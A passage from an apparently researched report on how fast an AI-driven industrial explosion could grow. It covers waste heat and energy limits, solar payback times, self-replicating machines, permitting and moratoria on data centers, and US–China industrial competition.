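| 6,000 terawatts | 300 times | 8 | 3.5 °C |
| 10,000 terawatts | 500 times | 9 | 6 °C |
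| 60,000 terawatts | 3,000 times | 12 | 30 °C |

The formula may slightly underestimate warming. Balbi and Lingam compare it with a climate simulation in which the United States and western Europe each released 1.2 watts of heat per square meter. The simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 degrees of warming there, while the formula gives 0.36. If the same gap held worldwide, one degree of warming would come at 55 to 70 times today's energy use.

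In *Estimating global warming from anthropogenic heat emissions*, Steiglechner, Martin and Feulner (2019) point out that a cleaner source such as fusion could keep energy use growing, but its energy would still turn into heat.

Solar panels add less heat per unit of electricity than nuclear reactors do, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat mainly by being darker than what they cover. Suppose a panel reflects 10 percent of sunlight, replaces ground that reflected 30 percent, and turns 20 percent into electricity. It then adds one unit of heat for each unit of electricity it produces. A nuclear reactor that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds three units, so solar power could supply about three times as much electricity for the same warming. Panels on bright desert sand would add more heat than in this example, and panels floating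 on dark ocean would add less.

According to the economic model in *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run*, long-run growth can continue only if people deal with waste heat. They could, for example, make Earth more reflective. Reflecting an extra 1 percent of incoming sunlight would remove about 3.4 watts per square meter, enough to cancel one degree of warming from waste heat, so 80 times today's energy use isn't a hard limit. At 3,000 times, people would have to reflect an extra 35 percent, which is hard to combine with running the economy on sunlight.

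### How many more chips could Earth power?

Davidson and colleagues get Forethought's five orders of magnitude for chip production on Earth by multiplying two factors. AI's share of the world's electricity could rise about 100-fold, from 0.1–0.3 percent in early 2025 to 10–30 percent, and solar power could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these give a 300,000-fold increase.

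There is probably less room for growth than that. If AI data centers now use about 30 gigawatts on average, they already use almost 1 percent of the world's electricity, so their share can rise only another 10- to 35-fold.

A 3,000-fold increase in energy use would also mean 60,000 terawatts, half the sunlight Earth absorbs. A panel with 25 percent efficiency delivers about 40 watts per square meter in a sunny place, averaged over day and night and after some losses. Covering all of Earth's land with such panels would produce about 6,000 terawatts at that rate, 300 times today's energy use. Reaching Davidson and Hadshar's ceiling of 10,000 terawatts for robots would require panels at sea too, or much more efficient ones.

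If AI's share of energy use rises 20-fold and total energy use rises 300-fold, the power available for chips grows 6,000-fold, or just under four orders of magnitude. If total energy use stops at 80 times today's level, the power for chips grows 1,600-fold, or a little over three orders of magnitude. Better chips could do more computing with the same power, up to physical limits.

The nine further orders of magnitude in space are possible because the sun gives off about 2 billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Machines in space can also radiate their heat without warming the planet. Computing suits space better than most industries do because it can send its results back as data. But nine orders of magnitude is 30 doublings, which would take 30 years even at one doubling a year. Companies would also have to make most of the equipment from material they found in space.

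### Why solar power slows growth

A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that ran entirely on such panels would take at least about seven days (0.69 × 10) to double, even if nothing but making panels used energy.

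Capital payback is the same idea applied to a whole industry. It is the time the industry needs to produce enough to replace its own buildings and equipment, including what its suppliers use.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* compares energy sources for plants that run nearly nonstop, without accounting for construction delays or consumption. Solar and nuclear costs are projections for 2030 unless the table gives another year.

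| Energy source | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as costly to extract | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, 2023 costs | 0.37 | 22 months |

A gas plant is fairly cheap to build, and its owner buys fuel as it runs, while nearly the whole cost of a solar farm is paid before it produces anything. The upfront cost matters little to an owner who can wait 25 years, but at a growth rate of 0.45 a year, the average panel in use is only about two years old, so most panels have delivered only a small part of their lifetime output.

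Solar without storage does almost as well as fossil fuels, but the factories would have to stop at night. Four hours of battery storage wouldn't get them through the night, so a reliable solar economy would need more storage and grow more slowly than the table shows. Wind, nuclear power or some gas could reduce the storage needed.

### What thermodynamics allows

In a later part of the series, Binder considers how short the payback time could get with decades of engineering, and describes a solar panel that resembles the plastic sheeting farmers spread over their fields. Robots would roll it out and staple it to the ground. It would last one year instead of 25, because a longer life adds little in an economy that doubles every few weeks.

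Each square meter weighs about 100 grams and takes about 4.1 megajoules to make. At 40 watts, it produces about 3.5 megajoules a day, so it generates the energy used to make it in 1.2 days. This rises to 1.7 days with local cables and converters, and to 10.4 days with batteries and a 1,000-kilometer power line.

The factories that make all this also take energy to build. For example, an aluminum smelting cell has to run for about 16 days before the energy that has gone into its aluminum matches the energy that went into the cell. In a slow economy this hardly matters, because the cell keeps working for years. In a fast one, most cells are new and have made little aluminum so far. Binder therefore adds a term that rises with the growth rate, g:

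payback time = 10.4 + 154 × g

The time is in days and g is the growth rate per day. Since g can be at most 1 divided by the payback time, the fastest possible rate satisfies 10.4 g + 154 g² = 1, which gives g = 0.054. The energy system would then double every 13 days.

| Included in the calculation | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make the panels, lines and batteries | 7 days |
| Energy to build the factories | 13 days |
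| Delays in production and construction | 16 days |

If the factories needed as much capital as today's do, the doubling time would be 32 days before counting delays.

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for separating a metal from its ore, and the best iron and aluminum plants already use no more than about twice that minimum. If every material in the design took only the minimum energy to produce, the 10.4-day payback time would fall to 3.4 days.

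These figures are upper limits on growth, not forecasts. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale and on a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. An AI model helped with the design and estimated the size of many of the factories. At 100 terawatts, the panels would need more iodine and cesium than today's known reserves contain, although seawater holds plenty of iodine and other cell designs might not need cesium.

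The calculation covers only energy. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up but is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have much longer supply chains. Even if a solar industry produced enough energy to double in two weeks, it could not grow that fast without enough chips for its robots.

### Flies, rats and nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar's case for very fast growth relies partly on how quickly fruit flies and rats multiply. A fruit fly takes about seven days to develop from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. One pair could therefore become about 100 flies in eight days, doubling about every day and a half. Rats multiply more slowly but are stronger and smarter, so they are a more cautious comparison.

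These animals have brains, senses and moving parts, and they copy themselves in days or weeks, using common elements and without extreme temperatures. So no law of physics prevents machines from doing the same.

But flies and rats start with food that other organisms have already made. In the NASA team's terms, they import most of their complicated parts. Rats can double every six weeks in a full granary, but the fields that supply the grain don't expand that fast. A fairer comparison for an economy would include the plants. Some algae make their own food and can still double in a few hours, using sunlight, water, air and dissolved minerals, but they don't make steel, carry electricity or build anything large.

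Animals also can't build whatever someone asks for. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that there is no code for programming a fruit fly. They suggest that artificial replicators might take instructions from AI, or might multiply first and then switch to making more complex machines. The cells of a growing embryo do something like the second, but they follow a plan that evolved over a very long time and produces only one kind of body. Nobody has shown that a replicator could multiply as fast as an insect and also make lathes or chips.

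Nanotechnology is supposed to close this gap. In Davidson and Hadshar's third stage, tiny machines build a wide range of structures and eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. They argue mainly that small things are faster to build. A cube a tenth as wide has ten times as much surface for its volume, so it can take in material and energy faster for its weight. Bacteria, which can double in hours, fit this pattern. The argument supports fast copying better than fast building of other things, because a billion tiny machines making a turbine still have to gather the material and put every piece in the right place.

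Tiny machines also need energy. If they covered the ground in a layer weighing 1 kilogram per square meter, took 40 megajoules per kilogram to make, and collected sunlight as well as the thin panel does, they would need more than 11 days to gather enough energy to copy themselves. A layer a tenth as heavy would need about one day. Binder concludes that nanotechnology would still take weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and send it long distances, but that a few days might be possible if it did everything locally.

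An economy growing at that speed would run out of room to grow on Earth almost immediately. Even if it doubled only every two weeks, in about four months its energy use would rise from today's level to the output of solar panels covering all of Earth's land.

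## How much could permits and politics slow construction?

In the United States, routine permits add months to a large project, while determined local opposition can add years or stop it. In 2026 opponents blocked or delayed data centers worth hundreds of billions of dollars, although developers may still build some of that capacity elsewhere. A single two-year delay would set an industrial explosion back by only two years, but the same delay at every new site could halve its growth rate.

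### Approvals in the United States

A data center, power plant or fab needs approvals from several local, state and federal offices. The table gives approximate approval times for projects that nobody contests.

| Approval | Which projects need it | Typical time | When it has to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning or land use | nearly all | 3 to 12 months | before construction |
| Major air permit | gas plants, large fabs, data centers with their own turbines | 12 to 18 months | before work on anything that emits |
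| Minor air permit | data centers with only backup generators | 3 to 6 months | before work on anything that emits |
| Wetlands permit | sites that would fill in wetlands or streams | 2 to 12 months | before earthwork there |
| Federal environmental review | projects that need federal land, money or permits | 1 to 3 years | before construction |
| Nuclear construction permit | reactors | 18 months or more | before construction |
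| Building permits | all | weeks to months | in stages, during construction |
| Wastewater permit | fabs, many power plants and data centers | 6 to 12 months | before operation |

A data center on private land often needs no federal environmental review, so zoning and air permits usually matter more. Under the older reading of the Clean Air Act, a developer that needed a major air permit couldn't put up the building until it had the permit. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would let developers start building non-emitting parts of a site before getting the permit.

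That change could save a lot of time. Suppose a developer applies for both approvals at once, and zoning takes six months, the air permit 15 and construction 18. If construction has to wait for the air permit, the site opens after 33 months. If crews can start as soon as the county approves the zoning, and install the generators last, it opens after 24 months. A two-year zoning fight would push the opening to 42 months under either rule.

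### China, Taiwan and Abu Dhabi

The nine-month gap VerWey found between American and Taiwanese fabs in the 2010s doesn't include permitting, so any difference in permit times would add to it.

In China, local governments often prepare industrial land and utilities before a company arrives. Chinese law gives officials 60 days to decide on a full environmental report, though companies need months to write one. Projects can move very quickly when the local government wants them. Tesla's Shanghai plant, for example, started trial production less than a year after groundbreaking.

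Taiwan puts most of its leading fabs in state-run science parks. The government reviews the environmental effects of a whole park, so each fab needs less review of its own. Residents can still stop an expansion. In 2023, TSMC gave up a planned site in Longtan after landowners protested.

Abu Dhabi has fewer obstacles. The state-linked company G42 announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus there in May 2025 and planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026, which leaves little time for anything except construction. The government controls the land and utilities, and no elected county board can refuse the project, but the campus needs American permission to import its chips.

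### How much have opponents blocked?

Estimates differ because researchers count different things. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI company 10a Labs, counts American projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its total for 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 worth $68 billion in the second quarter. Those 45 were more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter.

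Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts at least $260 billion of data center projects canceled in the first nine months of 2026, half of it in the third quarter. The count includes only projects that developers canceled after sustained local opposition, and it draws on surveys of public officials, regulatory filings and local media. The true figure is probably higher, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their cost. About half of the projects that met local opposition during the year were canceled.

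Other counts for the third quarter are lower. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reports that the climate company Relae counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition, up from seven a year earlier. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, puts the investment halted in that quarter at $64 billion, half of Heatmap's figure.

At $29 billion per gigawatt, $260 billion would pay for about 9 gigawatts of data centers. If the announced sums cover only buildings and power equipment, which might be a third of the full cost, they would correspond to about 27 gigawatts. AI data centers worldwide probably added about 20 gigawatts in 2026, so either figure is large. But developers often consider several sites for the same project, so a cancellation at one doesn't always reduce the total they build.

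Opposition is only one cause of delay. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports an estimate that up to half of the data centers due worldwide in 2026 could be late, and lists power constraints and equipment shortages among the reasons.

### Moratoria

A moratorium stops officials from approving new projects for a set period, usually while they write rules. In most states, at least one city or county had moved to pause data center construction by August 2026, as Aton reports in *Coming to a county near you* (2026).

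Many of these pauses last between 6 and 18 months, but some are much longer. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists a six-month pause in Harpersville, Alabama, an 18-month pause in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and a pause through 2031 in Independence County, Arkansas, where officials cited a limited water supply. All three acted before they had a specific proposal.

Local governments can also extend temporary pauses, as Baltimore County's council did when it added a year to its data center moratorium (Bansil, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*, 2026). Memphis chose a short pause instead of a one-year moratorium (Building Design+Construction, *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium*, 2026). In November, even Loudoun County, Virginia, the center of the American data center industry, paused approvals of data centers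 and electrical substations for 12 months (Cornfield, *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, 2026).

A few states have gone further. In June, New York's legislature passed a bill imposing a one-year halt on state permits for data centers that draw more than 20 megawatts, according to a North Dakota Legislature memo (2026). *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), an overview by the law firm McGuireWoods, reports that New York became the first state with a moratorium on the largest data centers, and that Texas halted new grid connections for data centers until its grid operator completes an audit. Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it in April, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*.

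### Electricity bills, water and noise

Disputes over electricity bills are probably the easiest to settle with money. If a utility spends $2 billion on lines and substations for a one-gigawatt data center and divides the cost among two million customers, each eventually pays $1,000, before interest. If the data center pays instead, its cost rises about 7 percent, from $29 billion to $31 billion. McGuireWoods reports that Florida, Tennessee, Oklahoma and New Jersey have passed laws to protect other customers from such costs.

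Water and noise problems depend more on the site. Closed-loop cooling reuses its water, but critics cited by TechSpot argue that even efficient systems can strain local supplies when the campus is large. Fans and generators can disturb neighbors day and night. A developer that builds its own gas plant to avoid the grid may face new objections to the plant.

### The November 2026 midterms

Candidates who campaigned against data centers did well in the midterm elections. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, describes large Democratic majorities in both houses of Congress and notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on rising utility bills. Voters also passed more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer.

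The issue probably didn't decide the national result. Hashim thinks AI determined votes only in some local races and ballot measures, and Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) also doubts that data centers changed many votes.

Even so, the winners could slow construction considerably. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, ran on a complete pause, which Heatmap reports could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned data centers. That is more than twice the current capacity of all the world's AI data centers, so developers would surely have left much of it unbuilt anyway. Hashim also cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned US expansion.

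If the United States accounts for 60 percent of the world's new AI capacity and no affected projects move abroad, a 45 percent cut in US additions would reduce worldwide additions by 27 percent. The world's AI capacity would then grow by a factor of 2.1 in a year instead of 2.5. The effect would probably be smaller, because some projects would move and some pauses would end early. Before the election, a speaker quoted in WilmerHale's *Data Centers and the 2026 Midterms* (2026) expected some places to replace broad pauses with rules that allow projects under certain conditions.

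### Attempts to speed up approvals

The federal government has been trying to make approvals faster. A 2023 law set deadlines of one year for shorter environmental reviews and two years for full ones. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centers above 100 megawatts and the power equipment that serves them, and to make federal land available. Some states have acted too, including West Virginia, which passed a law in 2025 exempting certain data centers and their power plants from local zoning.

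The clearest result so far is in nuclear power. In December 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its safety review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming after about 18 months, instead of the originally planned 27. The benefits are harder to see for data centers. Faster federal reviews don't help a project that a county board rejects, and cancellations kept rising after the president's order.

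New laws could also slow projects down. Pennsylvania now requires developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure and to get local consent before receiving state permits, according to McGuireWoods. Some bills in Congress could speed projects up, while others could slow them down. WilmerHale lists one that would give federal regulators more authority over connecting large users to the grid, and others that would make data centers bear more of the cost.

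### Would growth move elsewhere?

Binder argues that political restraint can't last, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would be enormously profitable. If one state kept robots out, companies would build in a neighboring one. If the United States refused and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If both refused, they would still have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology.

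Companies sometimes move projects to get approval, as xAI may have done when it put its turbines across the state line in Mississippi. But nearby towns don't always want the project either. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in nearby Hermantown, Minnesota. The number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and by midyear every state except Hawaii had at least one.

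But Binder's argument requires only one willing country, and it is stronger the faster that country could grow. Suppose the willing country starts with a twentieth as much industry as a country that refuses and doesn't grow. If its output doubles every year, it catches up in a little over four years, so voters in the other country would soon notice what they were giving up. If its output doubles every five years, catching up takes almost 22 years, and the other country's restraint could last through several governments.

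The willing country would also need equipment to get started. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and three companies make most large gas turbines, so a few governments could slow the country down by blocking exports. They would lose this power as the country learned to make the equipment itself.

### How much control do governments have?

Governments can restrict physical industry more easily than software. Someone with a copy of an AI model can send it abroad in hours, while a gigawatt data center takes up a lot of land, shows up in satellite images and needs a large power supply. Cunningham and colleagues note that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow AI deployment even if AI became technically able to accelerate its own progress.

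Control over the grid gives officials only partial control over construction, because some projects can generate their own power instead of waiting for a connection. S&P Global reports that about 55 gigawatts of new power capacity next to its users is in the first stages of construction in North America. It quotes the head of the utility NextEra, who expects more projects to go off the grid where a connection takes five to seven years. Such projects still need land, fuel and usually air permits, so officials keep some control over them. But limits on new construction don't affect chips already running, and those chips may be enough for the software loop.

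In the United States, thousands of local boards share this power. They can make rapid national expansion difficult, but none can block construction outside its own area. So politics could plausibly slow physical growth in one country for years. Preventing an industrial explosion everywhere would take a lasting agreement among many governments, including those that control the main suppliers.

### What would a two-year delay cost?

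If approvals cause a single two-year delay to the start of an industrial explosion, every later milestone comes two years later. If output doubles every year, the delay reduces output at any given date to a quarter of what it would have been, which is why Binder says a two-year head start means four times the production. If output doubles every five years, the delay reduces it by only 24 percent.

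A delay on every site also lowers the growth rate. Suppose companies pay for the equipment in each new factory and then wait two years for permission to use it. The capacity that starts work today then comes from the smaller economy of two years ago, and the growth rate g satisfies

g = g₀ × e^(−2g)

where g₀ is the growth rate without the delay. A doubling time of one year becomes two years, and a doubling time of five years becomes 6.2 years. The table shows how much output grows in ten years.

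| Approval delay | Doubling time of one year | Doubling time of five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 times | 4 times |
| Two years, once | 256 times | 3 times |
| Two years, on every site | 32 times | 3 times |

Companies would try hard to avoid the case in the last row. A finished one-gigawatt data center that stood idle for two years would waste about $12 billion, so developers have a strong reason to get approval before they buy equipment. If they also knew two years ahead how many sites they would need, a delay on every site would slow construction no more than a single delay.

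If output doubled every year and sites opened two years after companies applied for permits, companies would have to apply for four times as many sites as they were opening. The number of applications would also double every year. If officials could approve only a fixed number of similar sites each year, growth would stop being exponential, even if each review were short.

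## Which countries could lead an industrial explosion?

China looks best placed to lead an industrial explosion, even if American companies keep the best AI models. It manufactures more than any other country, installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots and adds power capacity much faster than the United States. An American head start in AI could outweigh these advantages, but only if output doubled quickly and the head start lasted long enough. Each country controls chips, tools or materials that the other would need.

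### What each loop rewards

The software loop runs on existing chips, so it favors whoever has the most chips and the best algorithms. Forethought therefore expects a software intelligence explosion to start in the United States, and thinks one company could end up with most of the power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that, of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, the United States had about 75 percent and China about 15 percent.

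The hardware loops bring in more countries, because they need fabs, tools and eventually whole industries.

| Asset | Main locations | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| AI models, chip design, AI data centers | United States | software and chip technology loops |
| Leading-edge fabs and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | chip technology and chip production loops |
| Chipmaking tools and materials | Netherlands, Japan, United States | chip technology and chip production loops |
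| General manufacturing, robot parts | China | chip production loop, wider industry |
| Cheap energy and open land | Gulf states | data centers, wider industry |

China would also gain more from the stage when AI directs human labor, since it has roughly eight times as many factory workers as the United States. The Gulf states have few workers, but that would stop mattering once robots did the work. Binder argues that a small country with automated industry could become militarily stronger than a much larger one that still relied on human workers. The Gulf states would still have to import their first robots and machine tools, as they now import their AI chips.

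### The United States and China in numbers

China accounts for about 28 percent of global manufacturing value added and the United States for about 17 percent, according to World Bank data cited in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026). China's share was under 9 percent in 2004. CSIS's *Measuring China's Manufacturing Might* puts China's manufacturing value added at $4.66 trillion in 2023, more than that of the United States, Japan and Germany combined.

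The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted 603,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2025, 354,000 of them in China (Popa 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*). The United States came second with nearly 38,500, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the same data.

| Measure | United States | China | China compared with the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of manufacturing value added | 17 percent | 28 percent | 1.6 times |
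| Electricity generated, 2025 | 4,400 TWh | about 10,500 TWh | 2.4 times |
| Industrial robots in use, 2024 | 400,000 | 2 million | 5 times |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 38,500 | 354,000 | 9 times |
| Power capacity added, 2025 | about 50 GW | about 540 GW | 10 times |
| Steel output, 2025 | about 80 million tons | about 960 million tons | 12 times |
| Share of shipbuilding, by tonnage | about 0.1 percent | more than 50 percent | over 500 times |
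| Newest chips made at home | 2-nanometer class | 5- to 7-nanometer class | behind |

China's lead is smallest when measured in money, because prices are lower there and American factories make more expensive products such as medicines and aircraft. For an industrial explosion, the physical measures are probably a better guide. China also leads the United States in the high-value sectors covered by ITIF's *China Now Produces Nearly One-Quarter of Global Output in Advanced Industries* (2026). *China's industrial progress opens doors for the world* (Lyu and Chen, 2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, notes that China is the only country with every category of industry in the United Nations classification. That should make it easier to expand a whole supply chain at once.

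The power figures need adjusting because most of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which reach full output only part of the time. China's actual generation rose by about 500 terawatt-hours in 2025, roughly four times the American increase and more than a tenth of total American generation.

China has become the largest maker of industrial robots as well as the largest buyer. Its share of world production rose from a quarter in 2023 to a third in 2024, passing Japan's, according to TechNode's *China installed nearly 300000 industrial robots in 2024* (2025). Excluding exports, Chinese brands sold 195,000 robots in 2025, or 32 percent of all robots installed worldwide. But their share of the Chinese market fell from 57 to 55 percent as foreign suppliers grew faster. The United States makes few industrial robots and buys mostly from Japanese and European companies.

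China's size explains much of its lead in robots. American factories still have more robots per worker than Chinese ones, according to IFR. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) ranks South Korea first, with 1,066 robots per 10,000 workers against a world average of 152. The Chinese market is also not growing explosively. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) gives a forecast of 5 to 10 percent growth a year through 2029, which would bring yearly installations to between 430,000 and 520,000.

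### Export controls and rare earths

The United States and its allies restrict sales to China of the best AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and advanced chipmaking tools, including all EUV machines. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, therefore makes its best chips with older lithography. TSMC reached volume production of 5-nanometer chips in 2020 and 2-nanometer chips in late 2025, so China is at least five years behind.

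Huawei's Ascend 910C, a Chinese AI chip from 2025, performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, around a third as many as Nvidia's B200. China has enough electricity to run less efficient chips, but it has more trouble making enough of them, because each one uses scarce wafers and memory. In June 2025 an American official estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and other estimates were several times higher. Even a million chips would have provided less than a tenth of the computing power the world added in 2025.

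American policy has also shifted. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, an older but still powerful chip.

The controls do less to limit robots, whose onboard computers don't need the newest chips. Many robots use Nvidia's Orin, which is made with an 8-nanometer process. But robots also need AI systems in data centers to plan and supervise their work. If China still has 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, it has about 6 million H100 equivalents. By Binder's estimate, that is enough to do the mental work of almost 100 million workers, about as many as work in Chinese factories. If an AI worker needs 100 times as much computing power as Binder assumes, the same chips could do the mental work of only about a million, and the controls would hold China back severely.

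China can also put pressure on other countries by restricting rare earth exports. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths and makes over 90 percent of rare earth magnets, which robot motors need. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and magnets made from them. Ford stopped work at a Chicago plant for a week that May because it lacked magnets, and Elon Musk said the controls had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robots.

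Robot parts are a similar weakness for the United States. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for an Optimus would cost nearly three times as much without Chinese suppliers. Denain and Rivière note that Chinese parts makers, robot companies and their customers work in the same manufacturing clusters, so they can improve designs much faster than Japanese suppliers spread over long distances. Chinese companies already sell four-legged robots for less than a tenth of what the American company Boston Dynamics charges.

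Magnets and gearboxes are much easier to replace than EUV machines. With enough money, other countries could probably build magnet plants in a few years, while China has been trying to develop EUV for much longer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese prototype could produce EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Even a short wait for magnets would be a serious setback during an industrial explosion, though, because rivals' output would keep doubling.

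### How much is a head start worth?

Suppose one country automates its industry L years before another, and afterward both double their output every D years. If the follower's industry was B times as large to begin with, the leader's output ends up at

2^(L/D) / B

times the follower's. With equal industries and a doubling time of one year, a two-year head start gives a fourfold lead. If the follower starts with three times as much industry, the lead shrinks to a third. Three is a reasonable guess for China, since the physical measures above range from about two to over ten.

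| Doubling time | Lead after a two-year head start, equal industries | Same, if the follower starts three times as large | Head start needed to match the larger follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16 times | 5.3 times | 10 months |
| 1 year | 4 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 years |
| 2 years | 2 times | 0.7 times | 3.2 years |
| 4 years | 1.4 times | 0.5 times | 6.3 years |

A head start is worth less in the early years, when most of the economy isn't growing quickly yet. In the earlier example, a tenth of the economy doubles every 1.2 years and the rest stays the same size. If a follower starts two years after the leader, the leader has grown by only 22 percent by then. Two years later, the leader is 57 percent larger than a follower that started at the same size. If the follower started three times as large, the leader would catch up about ten years after its own growth began.

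The mix of industries matters too. If a fifth of an economy could grow that fast instead of a tenth, its first doubling would take 3.1 years instead of 4.2. This favors China, where manufacturing is a much larger part of the economy than in the United States.

The follower might also grow faster. If it doubled its output every nine months and the leader every twelve, it would close a fourfold gap in six years, or in 15 months if it began with three times as much industry. Six years is a long time at these growth rates. If each country had begun with a fifth of the world's industry, the two would by then be using about 100 times as much energy as the world uses now, enough to warm the planet by more than one degree.

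### Would authoritarian states have an advantage?

Forethought's essay on intelligence explosions suggests that authoritarian countries such as China and Saudi Arabia might generally expand industry faster than democracies because of their strong industry and permissive regulation. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such regimes could still achieve industrial dominance if other countries reach human-level AI first.

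Faster permits are one possible advantage, but investment may matter more. A government that doesn't face voters can hold down consumption and put more output into new factories. China already invests about 40 percent of its GDP, roughly twice the American share. Binder's automated economy doubles every 20 months when it reinvests half its output, so one that reinvested 80 percent would double every 12.5 months. If the high-investment country started two years later, with as much industry as its rival had at the start, it would catch up 40 months after starting.

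Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Countries' output has recently doubled about every 30 years, so the comparison makes sense if the larger economy also has better technology. A country that doubled its output by building more of today's factories would have twice as many weapons, but they wouldn't be 30 years more advanced.

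Past growth is only mixed evidence that authoritarian states would lead an industrial explosion. A study co-authored by the economist Daron Acemoglu found that countries that became democratic had 20 percent higher GDP after 25 years than they would otherwise have had, or an extra 0.7 percent of growth a year (Dizikes 2019, *Researchers find vast gains in productivity after countries democratize*). Knutsen, in *Playing the long game*, agrees that the best recent evidence favors democracies. But satellite images of lights at night suggest that democracies grew more slowly between 2001 and 2013. Data covering 200 years also suggest that industrialization, rather than growth in general, may be one of the few things autocracies do better.

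All of this evidence comes from economies growing a few percent a year with human workers, so we can infer little from it about an economy where robots double output every year. Most authoritarian countries have far less industry than China, and the United States expanded production extremely fast in the Second World War while remaining a democracy. The advantage may therefore be mostly China's, and come more from its factories than from its form of government.

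### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argues that a leading country might become dominant without attacking anyone. If growth gets faster as an economy gets larger, a lead widens by itself. His example uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. With k at 0.1, a country that starts with an output of 2 reaches 10 after four years, while one that starts with 1 reaches only 1.7. The lead has grown from twofold to sixfold. With ordinary exponential growth, it would have stayed at twofold.

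Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world GDP, so the other three-quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to pull away from everyone else. He thinks the United States could reach that share through AI, since Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies already have more than half. They also lead in manufacturing, with the United States, the eurozone and Japan together accounting for 37 percent, compared with China's 28 percent. An alliance would have to stay united to use that advantage, while China has a single government.

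No country can make everything it needs, and China imported about $227 billion more in chips than it exported in 2024. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would keep its share, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in less than two years. It might therefore accept the loss, or threaten a cutoff to get better terms. This scenario assumes that all countries lose the same fraction of output, which seems unlikely, since a country without advanced chips might take much longer to recover than one that had to build magnet plants.

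Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. The leader has to invent new technology, while others can take apart its robots, hire away its experts or train their models on the output of its AI. Selling AI services would also spread production. An American AI might tell workers in German factories how to make better robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. Because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, Davidson expects most manufacturing to happen elsewhere even if American AI stays well ahead.

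Blocking this would take a large, coordinated effort, and companies that wanted foreign customers would resist it. Davidson considers it most likely that the United States and its allies would do it together, by extending their export controls on chips. One reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong replied that secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems rather than people held them. The reader argued that even a small country with a large enough head start could then outgrow the rest of the world, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Such secrecy might work for algorithms, but a buyer could still take apart an exported robot to see how it works.

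Space could give the United States another way to stay ahead. Nearly all of the sun's energy misses Earth, so a country that controlled industry in the rest of the solar system could eventually outproduce everyone on Earth. Forethought has discussed whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth, and how that prospect might affect a bargain between the two countries. SpaceX gives the United States a large lead in launches, but the first factories in space would need robots and machine tools from Earth, and China makes more of both than the United States does.
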